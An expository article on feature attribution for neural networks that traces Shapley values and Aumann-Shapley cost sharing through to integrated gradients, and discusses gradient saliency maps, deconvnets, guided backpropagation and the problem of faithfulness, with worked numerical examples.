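# Axioms and tests for feature attribution: integrated gradients, Shapley values and gradient saliency maps

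## Explaining a prediction by scoring its inputs

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each technique takes a model and one input and returns an *attribution*, a list of scores measuring how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) contributed to the output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the attribution as a picture of the same size, bright where the scores are high, and call it a *saliency map*. For a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, such a map might show a doctor which spots on the retina produced the grade.

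Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree both because some are wrong and because they measure different things under the same name.

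### Networks, gradients and the backward pass

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and outputs one or more numbers. An image classifier outputs one number for each class, called the *class score*, and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a classifier on 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Their classifier computes 1,000 scores for each image, and an attribution explains one of those scores.

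Layers of simple units lie between the input and the scores. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its *weights*, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labelled examples. The most common nonlinear function is the *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Without a nonlinear function, many layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a stack of linear functions is itself a linear function.

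This example uses a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two ReLU units, $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and one score, $f = 3A + 5B$. At the input $(2, 1)$, unit $A$ outputs 1, unit $B$ outputs 0, and the score is 3.

The *gradient* of the score is the list of its derivatives, one per input feature. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. Software computes the gradient with a *backward pass*, which applies the chain rule from the output down to the input. In the small network, the pass starts at the score and sends 3 back to $A$ and 5 back to $B$, the weights on their connections to the score. Each ReLU passes the signal through unchanged if its incoming sum was positive and stops it if the sum was negative, so the 3 gets through $A$ and the 5 stops at $B$. The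 3 is then multiplied by the weights $+1$ and $-1$ on the inputs, which gives the gradient $(3, -3)$. One backward pass yields the derivatives for all features, however many there are, which is why Simonyan and colleagues could describe their saliency maps as extremely quick to compute. Several later methods keep this procedure and change only the rule at the ReLU. Below, *plain gradient* means the exact derivative, with no rule altered.

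A gradient describes the model's behavior only near the input where it is computed. The gradient above is negative for $x_2$, so a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the score. But raising $x_2$ from 1 to 4 switches unit $A$ off and unit $B$ on, and the score rises from 3 to 10.

### Contribution and baseline

A linear model's output is easy to divide among its inputs, because each input's contribution is naturally its weight times its value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, with weights $w_1 = 1.05$ and $w_2 = 10$. If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, which add up to the predicted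 115,000. (The paper misprints the second contribution as 1,000.) Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug linear models.

Ranking the inputs by their weights alone, 1.05 and 10, reverses the order. That ranking is also correct for someone deciding where to put the next dollar, because the weights measure sensitivity, which differs from contribution even in a model this simple.

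A feature's contribution also depends on the reference input, or *baseline*, used for comparison. The figures above use the baseline $(0, 0)$, which represents someone who invested nothing. Suppose the baseline is instead a cousin who put 95,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second. The model predicts 99,750 dollars for the cousin, and the difference of 15,250 splits into 5,250 for the first investment and 10,000 for the second. The second investment now contributes more than the first, although neither the model nor the investor has changed. In general, with a baseline $x'$, feature $i$ of a linear model contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and the contributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For images, the usual baseline is an all-black picture, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is normally close to zero.

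In a deep network, each pixel affects the output through many weights rather than one. Which of those weights matter depends on which ReLUs are active, and that depends on all the other pixels. The obvious substitute for the weight is the gradient, which makes a feature's score its gradient times its value. Two small functions show the problem with this score.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times value gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only feature and moving it from the baseline 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. A classifier whose score has saturated can behave the same way, so that small changes to a decisive pixel don't move the score.

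The other function is a product, $f = x_1x_2$, which Sarpong and Commey work through at the input $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, the output rises by 1. Gradient times value gives each feature 1, so the scores add up to twice the actual change. Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to 0, so removing features one at a time produces the same double count. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature one half. With baseline $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients instead gives 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both integrated gradients results are correct, since each explains the change from a different baseline.

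Ancona and colleagues proposed that, ideally, the scores of any group of features should add up to the drop in output when the whole group is set to zero. No method can meet this requirement in the product example, because each of the two features would need a score of 1 and their total would also have to be 1. A single score per feature can't record that two features matter only together. The five methods that Ancona and colleagues compared meet the requirement for groups of every size only when the model behaves linearly, and in that case all five give identical scores. For nonlinear models, someone has to choose what counts as a fair division.

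### Plausible maps and faithful maps

An attribution is *faithful* if it reflects what the model computes and *plausible* if it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers had habitually confused the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast of reoffending along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

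Faithfulness matters in ordinary uses of attribution. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions the clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and the developer who is looking for the spurious feature behind a mistake. American lenders must by law state the principal reasons when they refuse a loan, and if a model made the decision, those reasons should be the factors that determined its output. Faithfulness also matters to people who want to check AI systems by looking inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends attribution for triage and initial auditing, and describes how researchers apply the same methods to a network's internal representations. A method that produces a convincing picture whatever the network computes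 would give such an auditor false confidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution and several newer tools produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Faithful saliency maps are hard to tell from plausible ones because there is no known correct map to compare them with. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, and the saliency map highlights the leaf. The network may rely on leaves to recognise this butterfly, or it may rely on the wings and the method has assigned the credit wrongly. The map would look the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar photograph to argue against a popular check that counts how much of the attribution falls inside a human-drawn box around the object, and so measures agreement with a person's idea of where the evidence lies. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth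 Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction between the features that determine the label in the world and the features that affect the model's output. Only the latter bear on faithfulness, and they are difficult to establish for natural data.

Human judgement does not establish whether an explanation reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to mark its explanations, they would not need them. Ancona and colleagues add that people favour maps that match their own expectations over maps that may follow the network more closely. Nor does a measurable benefit to users show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better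 at spotting the model's errors, even though the system picked the highlighted words at random.

Researchers have no agreed interpretation of a network's weights against which to check an attribution, even though anyone with the file can read every weight. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers approach through proxies.

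### Two ways of vetting a method

One response is to state the properties that any fair attribution must have, then work out mathematically which methods have them. For example, a feature that the function ignores should get zero, and the scores should add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017, using axioms that economists had developed for sharing the cost of joint projects, and arrived at a method they named integrated gradients. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate the method's errors from the model's, or from the side effects of feeding a network altered images unlike any it was trained on. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom needs no images and holds for every model the theorem covers. The weak point is the choice of axioms. Sarpong and Commey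 conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. The product function shows that the choice of baseline is one of them, and the two properties above do not constrain that choice.

The other response is to run experiments that a bad method should fail. In the linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so scrambling the weights also scrambles the explanation. If a method's map stays the same when the weights are scrambled, it cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, after noticing that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A major advantage of these tests is that nobody has to know the correct map to run them.

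Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A procedure that printed the network's weights in a meaningless order would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights changed. Experiments that try to measure faithfulness directly, by removing the highest-scored features and observing the output, also need a baseline, because something has to replace the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, the choice of replacement determines which attribution methods score best.

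Neither approach will find a method that is always faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Still, a method that loses detail is different from one whose maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, and methods of the second kind were widely used by the mid-2010s.

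It is not immediately clear whether experiments alone would have led researchers to abandon the unfaithful methods, or to do so about as soon, if nobody had brought the axioms over from economics. This is because the axioms and the experiments gave different results. Sundararajan and colleagues had faulted both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU on the backward pass, for giving zero credit in flat regions like the one above. A year later, the plain gradient passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, while guided backpropagation failed them.

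## Fair division of joint costs, 1953 to 2011

The axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017 began as rules for dividing the cost of a shared facility among its users. Suppose two towns need a water plant. A plant would cost 6 million dollars for the first town alone, 8 million for the second alone, and 10 million for both. Building together saves 4 million, but the towns have to agree on how to split the cost. If each town paid only what it adds to the cost of serving the other, the first would pay 2 million and the second 4 million, leaving 4 million unpaid.

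### Shapley's axioms and formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a general version of this problem. He described a group undertaking by a function $v$ that gives, for every subset $S$ of the participants, the amount $v(S)$ that $S$ could earn (or, in a cost problem, would have to spend) on its own. He then looked for a rule that assigns each participant a share and meets these conditions:

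- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the amount for the whole group. Applied to attributions, this is *completeness*.
- *Symmetry*: two participants who add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- *Null player*: a participant who adds nothing to any subset gets zero. Economists also call this condition *dummy*.
- *Additivity*: if a problem is the sum of two separate problems, each participant's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

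Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms instead of four, because Shapley's original version combined efficiency and the null player condition in one.

Exactly one rule meets all the conditions. Let the participants arrive one at a time, charge each the amount it adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders of arrival. With $n$ participants, the share of participant $i$ is

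$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $R$, and $P_i^R$ is the set of participants who arrive before $i$ in order $R$. If the first town arrives first, it pays 6 and the second pays the remaining 4. If the second town arrives first, it pays 8 and the first pays 2. The averages are 4 for the first town and 6 for the second.

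No other rule satisfies the axioms. The towns' problem can be split into three simpler ones: a cost of 6 that only the first town causes, a cost of 8 that only the second causes, and a saving of 4 that appears only when both take part. By the null player condition and efficiency, the first town bears all of the 6 and the second all of the 8. By symmetry and efficiency, they share the saving equally. By additivity, the first town then pays $6 - 2 = 4$ and the second pays $8 - 2 = 6$. Any problem, with any number of participants, splits in exactly one way into amounts that each appear only when every member of a particular subset takes part. The axioms require the members of that subset to share the amount equally and everyone else to get none of it.

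Each condition rules out a familiar way of splitting a bill. An equal split, 5 and 5, violates the null player condition, because a town that caused no cost would still pay half. Always charging the first town as if it had arrived first, which gives 6 and 4, violates symmetry. Charging only the added costs, 2 and 4, violates efficiency. The popular rule of splitting the 10 in proportion to the stand-alone costs of 6 and 8, which gives about 4.29 and 5.71, violates additivity. Suppose the first town also needs a pump that costs 2 and serves nobody else. If the towns settle the two bills separately, the first town pays $4.29 + 2 = 6.29$. If they combine the bills, the stand-alone costs become 8 and 8, the total becomes 12, and the first town pays 6. Additivity requires each town to owe the same amount whether the bills are combined or separate.

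Additivity therefore requires consistent bookkeeping, and the null player condition expresses most of the idea of fairness. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, call it the central equity postulate of Shapley's theory and explain it as a ban on cross-subsidies, meaning that people shouldn't pay for costs they didn't cause. They also point out that societies often choose the opposite principle. Postal services, for example, charge the same for rural and urban letters, although rural delivery costs more. The two principles are incompatible, so adopting the null player axiom means rejecting such subsidies.

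Shapley himself had a different use for the value, which he described in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. In his first example, a landlord owns a cornfield and the peasants own only their labour. Suppose there are two peasants, and one can produce a crop worth 6 while both together can produce a crop worth 9. The landlord is equally likely to join the coalition first, second or third, and adds 0, 6 or 9 respectively, so his share is 5 and each peasant gets 2. In a competitive labour market, each peasant would earn what the last worker adds, which is 3, and the landlord would keep 3. Shapley's division depends on the whole production curve, not only on its slope at full employment, which determines the competitive wage.

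Shapley put quotation marks around "fair" when he described his division. The division rewards bargaining power. In another of his examples, one trader owns a left glove, two traders own a right glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the left glove gets 67 cents and the others get 17 cents each. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, accordingly defines the value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game.

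### Dividing a cost that depends on quantities

Shapley's formula treats each participant as either in or out, but most costs also depend on how much each user wants. For two users, a cost function $C(q_1, q_2)$ gives the total cost of meeting demands $q_1$ and $q_2$. There are two natural ways to extend the formula to such a function.

The *Shapley-Shubik method*, named after Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, treats each user as one participant that arrives with its whole demand. It depends only on the cost at points where each user gets either all of its demand or none of it. The *Aumann-Shapley method* treats every tiny unit of demand as a separate participant, and each user pays the total for its units.

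The mathematics for the second approach came from Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) and the book they published in 1974. They studied games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Neyman's *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (2001) gives the example of a corporation with an "ocean" of minor stockholders. Aumann and Shapley kept linearity, symmetry and efficiency, and added *positivity*, which requires that nobody get a negative share if enlarging a coalition never lowers its worth. They proved that exactly one solution exists on each of several large classes of such games, though none exists on the class of all such games.

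For smooth functions, the solution has a simple form. When millions of tiny players arrive in random order, those who have arrived at any moment are almost exactly a scaled-down copy of the whole population. A moment at which all of the first user's units have arrived and none of the second's practically never occurs. The average over orders therefore reduces to an average along the straight line, or diagonal, from zero demand to full demand. User $i$ pays

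$$q_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq_1, \ldots, tq_n)\,dt.$$

The derivative is the *marginal cost*, the rate at which total cost rises as demand $i$ alone increases. The *diagonal formula* averages this rate as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final size, then multiplies the average by the user's quantity.

When the cost function is $C = q_1^2q_2$ and both demands equal 1, the total cost is 1. On the diagonal, where $q_1 = q_2 = t$, the marginal costs are $2q_1q_2 = 2t^2$ and $q_1^2 = t^2$. The Aumann-Shapley shares are the averages of these marginal costs over $t$ from 0 to 1, which are 2/3 and 1/3. Under Shapley-Shubik, the first user to arrive adds nothing, because the cost is zero when either demand is zero, and the second adds the full 1. Each user arrives first in one of the two possible orders, so each pays 1/2.

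Dividing the demands into smaller units moves the second answer toward the first. If each user's demand is divided into $m$ equal units and the $2m$ units arrive in random order, the second user's share is $(2m+1)/(6m)$. This is 1/2 for $m = 1$, 5/12 for $m = 2$ and 0.35 for $m = 10$, and it approaches 1/3 as the units shrink. The methods disagree because they count different things as participants. Shapley's axioms determine the division only after someone has chosen the participants.

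### Telephone bills and the axioms of 1982

The diagonal formula soon had a practical use. Large organisations buy telephone service in bulk, at a price that depends on total use in complicated ways, and then have to bill many small users. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (Billera, Heath and Raanan, 1978) presents a method for setting rates that are "fair" and recover the whole cost. The method treats the calls as a game with a continuum of players and uses the game's value to set the rates. The paper also works through an actual case. Cornell University, where the three researchers worked, adopted the method for its internal telephone billing, according to *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982).

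In papers published in 1982, Louis Billera and David Heath, and independently Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman, derived the same prices from axioms about costs. These axioms give an administrator a way to defend a phone bill without referring to infinite games. Samet and Tauman state the conditions as follows. Changing the units, for example from kilograms to tons, must not change what anyone pays (*rescaling*). Goods that play the same role in the cost must have the same price, so red and blue cars must be priced the same if the factory's costs depend only on the total number of cars (*consistency*). If the cost is the sum of labour and materials, each price must be the sum of a labour price and a materials price (*additivity*). If producing more never lowers the cost, no price may be negative (*positivity*). Finally, the prices must recover exactly the total cost (*cost sharing*).

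Only the Aumann-Shapley prices meet all of these conditions. Shapley-Shubik fails on consistency. Suppose the cost is the cube of the total number of cars, and a factory makes one red car and two blue ones, for a total cost of 27. Under Shapley-Shubik, the red car costs 10 and each blue car costs 8.50, although the cars differ only in color. Under Aumann-Shapley, every car costs 9.

The axioms determine the division of $q_1^2q_2$ as well, without any appeal to a diagonal or to random arrivals. Start from the identity

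$$6q_1^2q_2 + 2(q_1+q_2)^3 + 6q_1^3 = (2q_1+q_2)^3 + q_2^3.$$

At $(1,1)$ both sides equal 28. By consistency, the users split $(q_1+q_2)^3 = 8$ into 4 and 4. In $(2q_1+q_2)^3 = 27$, each unit of the first good counts as two units of the second, so rescaling and consistency give 18 and 9. The terms $q_1^3$ and $q_2^3$ each depend on only one user, who pays the full amount. If $s$ is the first user's share of $q_1^2q_2$, then by additivity $6s + 8 + 6 = 18$, so $s = 2/3$. The general proof uses the same idea, because any polynomial cost can be built from powers of weighted sums, and polynomials approximate all smooth cost functions.

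Samet and Tauman also showed that, without the cost-sharing condition, the other four axioms permit any weighted average of the marginal costs along the diagonal, with the same weights for every good and every cost function. Equal weights give Aumann-Shapley prices. Putting all the weight on the end of the diagonal gives *marginal-cost prices*, the derivatives at the quantities produced. The equivalent for a neural network is the plain gradient. In the example above, the marginal costs at $(1,1)$ are 2 and 1, so marginal-cost pricing would collect 3 for a service that costs 1.

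Samet and Tauman proved that marginal-cost prices are the only ones, up to a constant factor, that satisfy rescaling, consistency, additivity and a stronger version of positivity. The stronger version requires prices to be nonnegative whenever costs don't fall near the current output, whatever happens at lower output. No price rule can meet it and also recover the total cost in every case. Economists thus had a precise version of the difference between sensitivity and contribution, since this local requirement leads to the gradient at a point, while requiring prices to recover the total cost leads to an average of gradients.

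Additivity, the least intuitive of the axioms, can be replaced by other conditions. Samet and Tauman derived it from two plainer ones. A bundle of two goods should cost the sum of their prices, and the price of shoes should not depend on the cost of cars if a firm makes the two independently. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young instead characterised the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and *monotonicity*, which means that if a participant adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first game. He then gave a similar characterisation of Aumann-Shapley prices for differentiable cost functions. Monotonicity matters there because of incentives. If a division of a firm finds a way to lower the marginal cost of its product at every level of output, the firm shouldn't charge the division more as a result.

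Several sets of axioms lead to the same prices, but this is only limited evidence that the method isn't arbitrary, because the sets overlap heavily. All of them contain some condition, like the one about red and blue cars, that treats units of demand as the participants. The results also need assumptions about the cost function, usually that it is smooth. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, had to prove existence and uniqueness separately for two classes of cost functions with kinks, including piecewise linear functions.

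### Paths, and costs that never fall

Both methods can be described as ways of building up demand. Imagine a producer who starts with nothing and increases the quantities step by step until every user has what it asked for, without ever reducing any of them. Each user pays for the cost increases that occur while its own quantity grows. If $\gamma(t)$ is the list of quantities at time $t$, with $\gamma(0) = 0$ and $\gamma(1) = q$, user $i$ pays

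$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The payments add up to the total cost on any path, because every increase in cost is charged to some user. This kind of division is called a *path method*. The Aumann-Shapley method uses the diagonal path, while the Shapley-Shubik method averages over paths that complete one user's demand before starting on the next.

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that every additive cost-sharing method satisfying dummy is an average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. He had stated the theorem in this form in an earlier working paper. It assumes that demands start from zero, the shares add up to the cost, no share is negative, and the cost never falls as demand rises. Moulin and Vohra make the same assumptions for goods that come in whole units, and their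 proof repeatedly uses the assumption that shares are nonnegative.

Without the ban on negative shares, a rule can satisfy the other axioms and still not be an average of path methods. For $C = q_1q_2$ at $(1,1)$, the path that completes the first user's demand first gives shares of 0 and 1, and the reverse path gives 1 and 0. Twice the first division minus the second gives $-1$ and 2. Applied to every cost function, this rule is additive, satisfies dummy and recovers the total cost, but it isn't an average of path methods because one of its weights is negative. The ban excludes this rule and makes sense in cost sharing, where nobody's demand can reduce the total. If some demands did reduce the total, negative shares might be reasonable, and the ban would have to be dropped or changed. Researchers later disputed whether the theorem carries over to neural networks, whose outputs can rise or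 fall as an input increases.

A very wide range of methods satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. The table shows how different methods divide the cost $C = q_1^2q_2$ when the first user wants 1 unit and the second wants 2, for a total cost of 2. It includes a third path method, *serial cost sharing*, in which each user's quantity grows at the same speed and stops when it reaches that user's demand.

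| Method | How demand builds up | First user pays | Second user pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | In proportion to final demands | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley-Shubik | One whole demand at a time, averaged over orders | 1 | 1 |
| Serial cost sharing | At equal speed until each demand is met | 2/3 | 4/3 |

All three methods satisfy additivity and dummy, but they can give different answers even about which user should pay more. Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* uses further axioms to choose between them. Aumann-Shapley follows from independence of units and the requirement that interchangeable goods have the same price. Independence of units and *demand monotonicity*, under which asking for more never lowers a user's bill, lead to the family of methods based on orders of arrival. Requiring that users be treated symmetrically then selects Shapley-Shubik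 from this family. Serial cost sharing follows from demand monotonicity and a cap on charges for interchangeable goods, but it depends on the units, since "equal speed" means little when one user wants litres and another wants kilowatt-hours.

Aumann-Shapley does not satisfy demand monotonicity. Take $C = q_1q_2/(q_1+q_2)$. When both users want 1 unit, each pays 0.25. If the first user triples its demand to 3, its bill falls to about 0.19, while the bill of the second user, whose demand has not changed, rises to about 0.56. An economist has good reason to prefer Shapley-Shubik if the worry is that users will inflate their demands, but Aumann-Shapley if the worry is two prices for identical cars.

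### From bills to explanations

Mukund Sundararajan, who later helped to develop integrated gradients, first used these ideas to explain changes in business figures. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) consider a function whose variables move from known initial to known final values, and ask how much each variable contributes to the change in the function. In their leading example, a manufacturer's spending on an imported part is the product of the amount bought, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The factory controls the amount, the purchasing department negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. A fair division here is one that blames or rewards managers for the part of the change they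 caused.

Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These total 130.5, but the actual change is 86. Sun and Sundararajan's formula for a product of three variables comes from averaging the derivatives along the straight line between the two states. It assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

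Unlike cost sharing, which always starts at zero, the new setting allows any set of values as the starting point. It also allows the function to fall when a variable rises, so negative attributions become meaningful. Sun and Sundararajan therefore replaced the ban on negative shares with a conditional version: if the function never falls as a variable increases, an increase in that variable can't receive a negative score. They required completeness throughout and combined this condition with dummy, additivity, equal treatment of variables (*anonymity*), and *affine scale invariance*, which means that changing a variable's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the attributions.

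They proved that exactly one method satisfies these axioms for any function that is the sum of a multilinear part and an additively separable part. A *multilinear* function is a sum of products, each containing any variable at most once, as in the spending example. An *additively separable* function is a sum of functions of one variable each. The values of a multilinear function at the corners of the box between the initial and final states determine its values throughout the box. Any smooth path through the box therefore gives the same attributions as some weighted average over the orders in which the variables could switch from old values to new. Scale invariance keeps the weights the same for all starting and final values, and anonymity gives every order equal weight. The equally weighted average is the Shapley-Shubik method. Aumann-Shapley meets the same axioms, so the two methods coincide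 on these functions.

Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree at all starting and final values only for functions in this class. The function $q_1^2q_2$ is outside it because $q_1$ appears squared in a product with another variable, and the two methods divided it differently. Both methods still satisfy every axiom on the list, so outside the class the axioms don't determine which one to use. Someone who wants a unique answer for these functions needs another axiom and a reason to accept it.

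The axioms also don't determine which variables to use. In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, an advertiser buys clicks from search pages and from other websites. The price of a search click rises from 1 to 2 dollars, and the number of search clicks stays at 100. The price of a website click rises from 1 to 2 cents, and the number of website clicks rises from 100 to 10,000. The advertiser's total spending rises from 101 to 400 dollars, but the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to about 4 cents because most clicks now come from websites. If the analysis uses only the total number of clicks and the average price, the attribution to price is about $-2{,}397$ dollars. If it treats the two kinds of clicks separately and adds the results, the attribution to price is $+150.50$ dollars. Sun and Sundararajan consider the second answer more meaningful, and it plainly is, since both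 prices went up. But their judgement relies on knowledge of advertising, and both calculations satisfy the axioms.

Sun and Sundararajan limited their model to functions that the analyst knows exactly and that are "not learned from data". A formula for advertising spending meets that condition by construction, and people agreed beforehand on what each of its variables means. The cost-sharing theorems also take the cost function as given, so two factories with identical costs charge identical prices even if one uses robots and the other uses hand tools. Economists had no reason to want anything else, because they wrote their axioms to decide who should pay, not to describe how a machine computes.

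## Gradient saliency maps judged by eye, 2013 to 2016

Sun and Sundararajan had excluded functions learned from data, but computer-vision researchers wanted to explain those functions. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that nobody knew why such networks worked so well, and that researchers could therefore find better ones only by trial and error.

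The winning network was *convolutional*, meaning that most of its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position. *Max-pooling* layers then shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The methods in this section all send a signal backward through these layers and differ mainly in what they do to it at a ReLU.

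### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score $S$. They reasoned that in a linear model the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S(I) \approx w^{T}I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

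A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the saliency map shows the largest of their absolute values. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a pixel that lowers the score when brightened looks the same as one that raises it.

Because $w$ is an exact derivative, it has a definite meaning whatever the picture looks like. Simonyan and colleagues also expected the pixels with large derivatives to mark the object's location. Apart from sample pictures, their main evidence came from a contest to draw boxes around objects. They gave the most and least salient pixels to a segmentation program as examples of object and background, and drew a box around the region it returned. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the contest winner, which was trained on human-drawn boxes, and 50.0% for the team's own box-trained entry from the year before. This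 was a good result for a network trained without boxes, though it depended partly on the segmentation program.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, found it striking that most explanation methods relied on the gradient even though neuroimaging researchers considered it unsuitable for interpretation. Suppose $x_1$ contains a signal plus noise, $x_2$ contains only the same noise, and a model recovers the signal by computing $x_1 - x_2$. The gradient gives the two inputs weights of equal size. This correctly reflects the model's use of $x_2$, but it is misleading about the data because $x_2$ contains no signal.

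### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus instead wanted to see which patterns excite the units in the middle of a network, so they tried to run the network in reverse. Their *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet, starts from one active unit, sets all others in its layer to zero, and works down to the pixels. At each max-pooling layer, it puts the signal back where the largest value had been, using positions recorded on the forward pass. It then applies a ReLU and runs the filters in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus added the backward ReLU because feature maps never contain negative numbers, so a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't either.

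Simonyan and colleagues noticed that the deconvnet matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU. Let $z$ be a ReLU's input on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that reaches the ReLU from above on the backward pass. Backpropagation lets $R$ through if $z > 0$, whereas the deconvnet lets it through if $R > 0$, whatever $z$ was.

They called the two rules slightly different, but the difference can reverse the signs in an explanation. In the small network from the first section, $f = 3A + 5B$ with $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, the gradient at $(2, 1)$ is $(3, -3)$. The deconvnet also passes the 5 back through unit $B$, which is off at this input, so it gives $3 - 5 = -2$ for $x_1$ and $-3 + 5 = 2$ for $x_2$. It gives the same values at every other input, because the rule never uses the input. In networks with max-pooling, the deconvnet's map depends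 on the input only through the recorded positions. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, showed the effect on a digit classifier without pooling layers. When the digit was rotated, the deconvnet's map did not follow it.

Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to improve the 2012 network. The pictures revealed poorly formed filters in its lowest layers, and smaller filters, moved in smaller steps, produced cleaner pictures and better classification. As a check, they slid a grey square across some images and found that a feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in its visualisation. They concluded that this validated their other visualisations too, though three displayed examples are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The check supports the location of the pattern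 but does not show whether the detail inside it is right.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, though the paper was mainly about building an accurate network without max-pooling layers. The deconvnet had no recorded positions to use in that network, and it failed to produce recognisable images for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined the two rules, letting $R$ through only if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$. They blocked negative signals because these come from units that reduce the activity of the unit being visualised.

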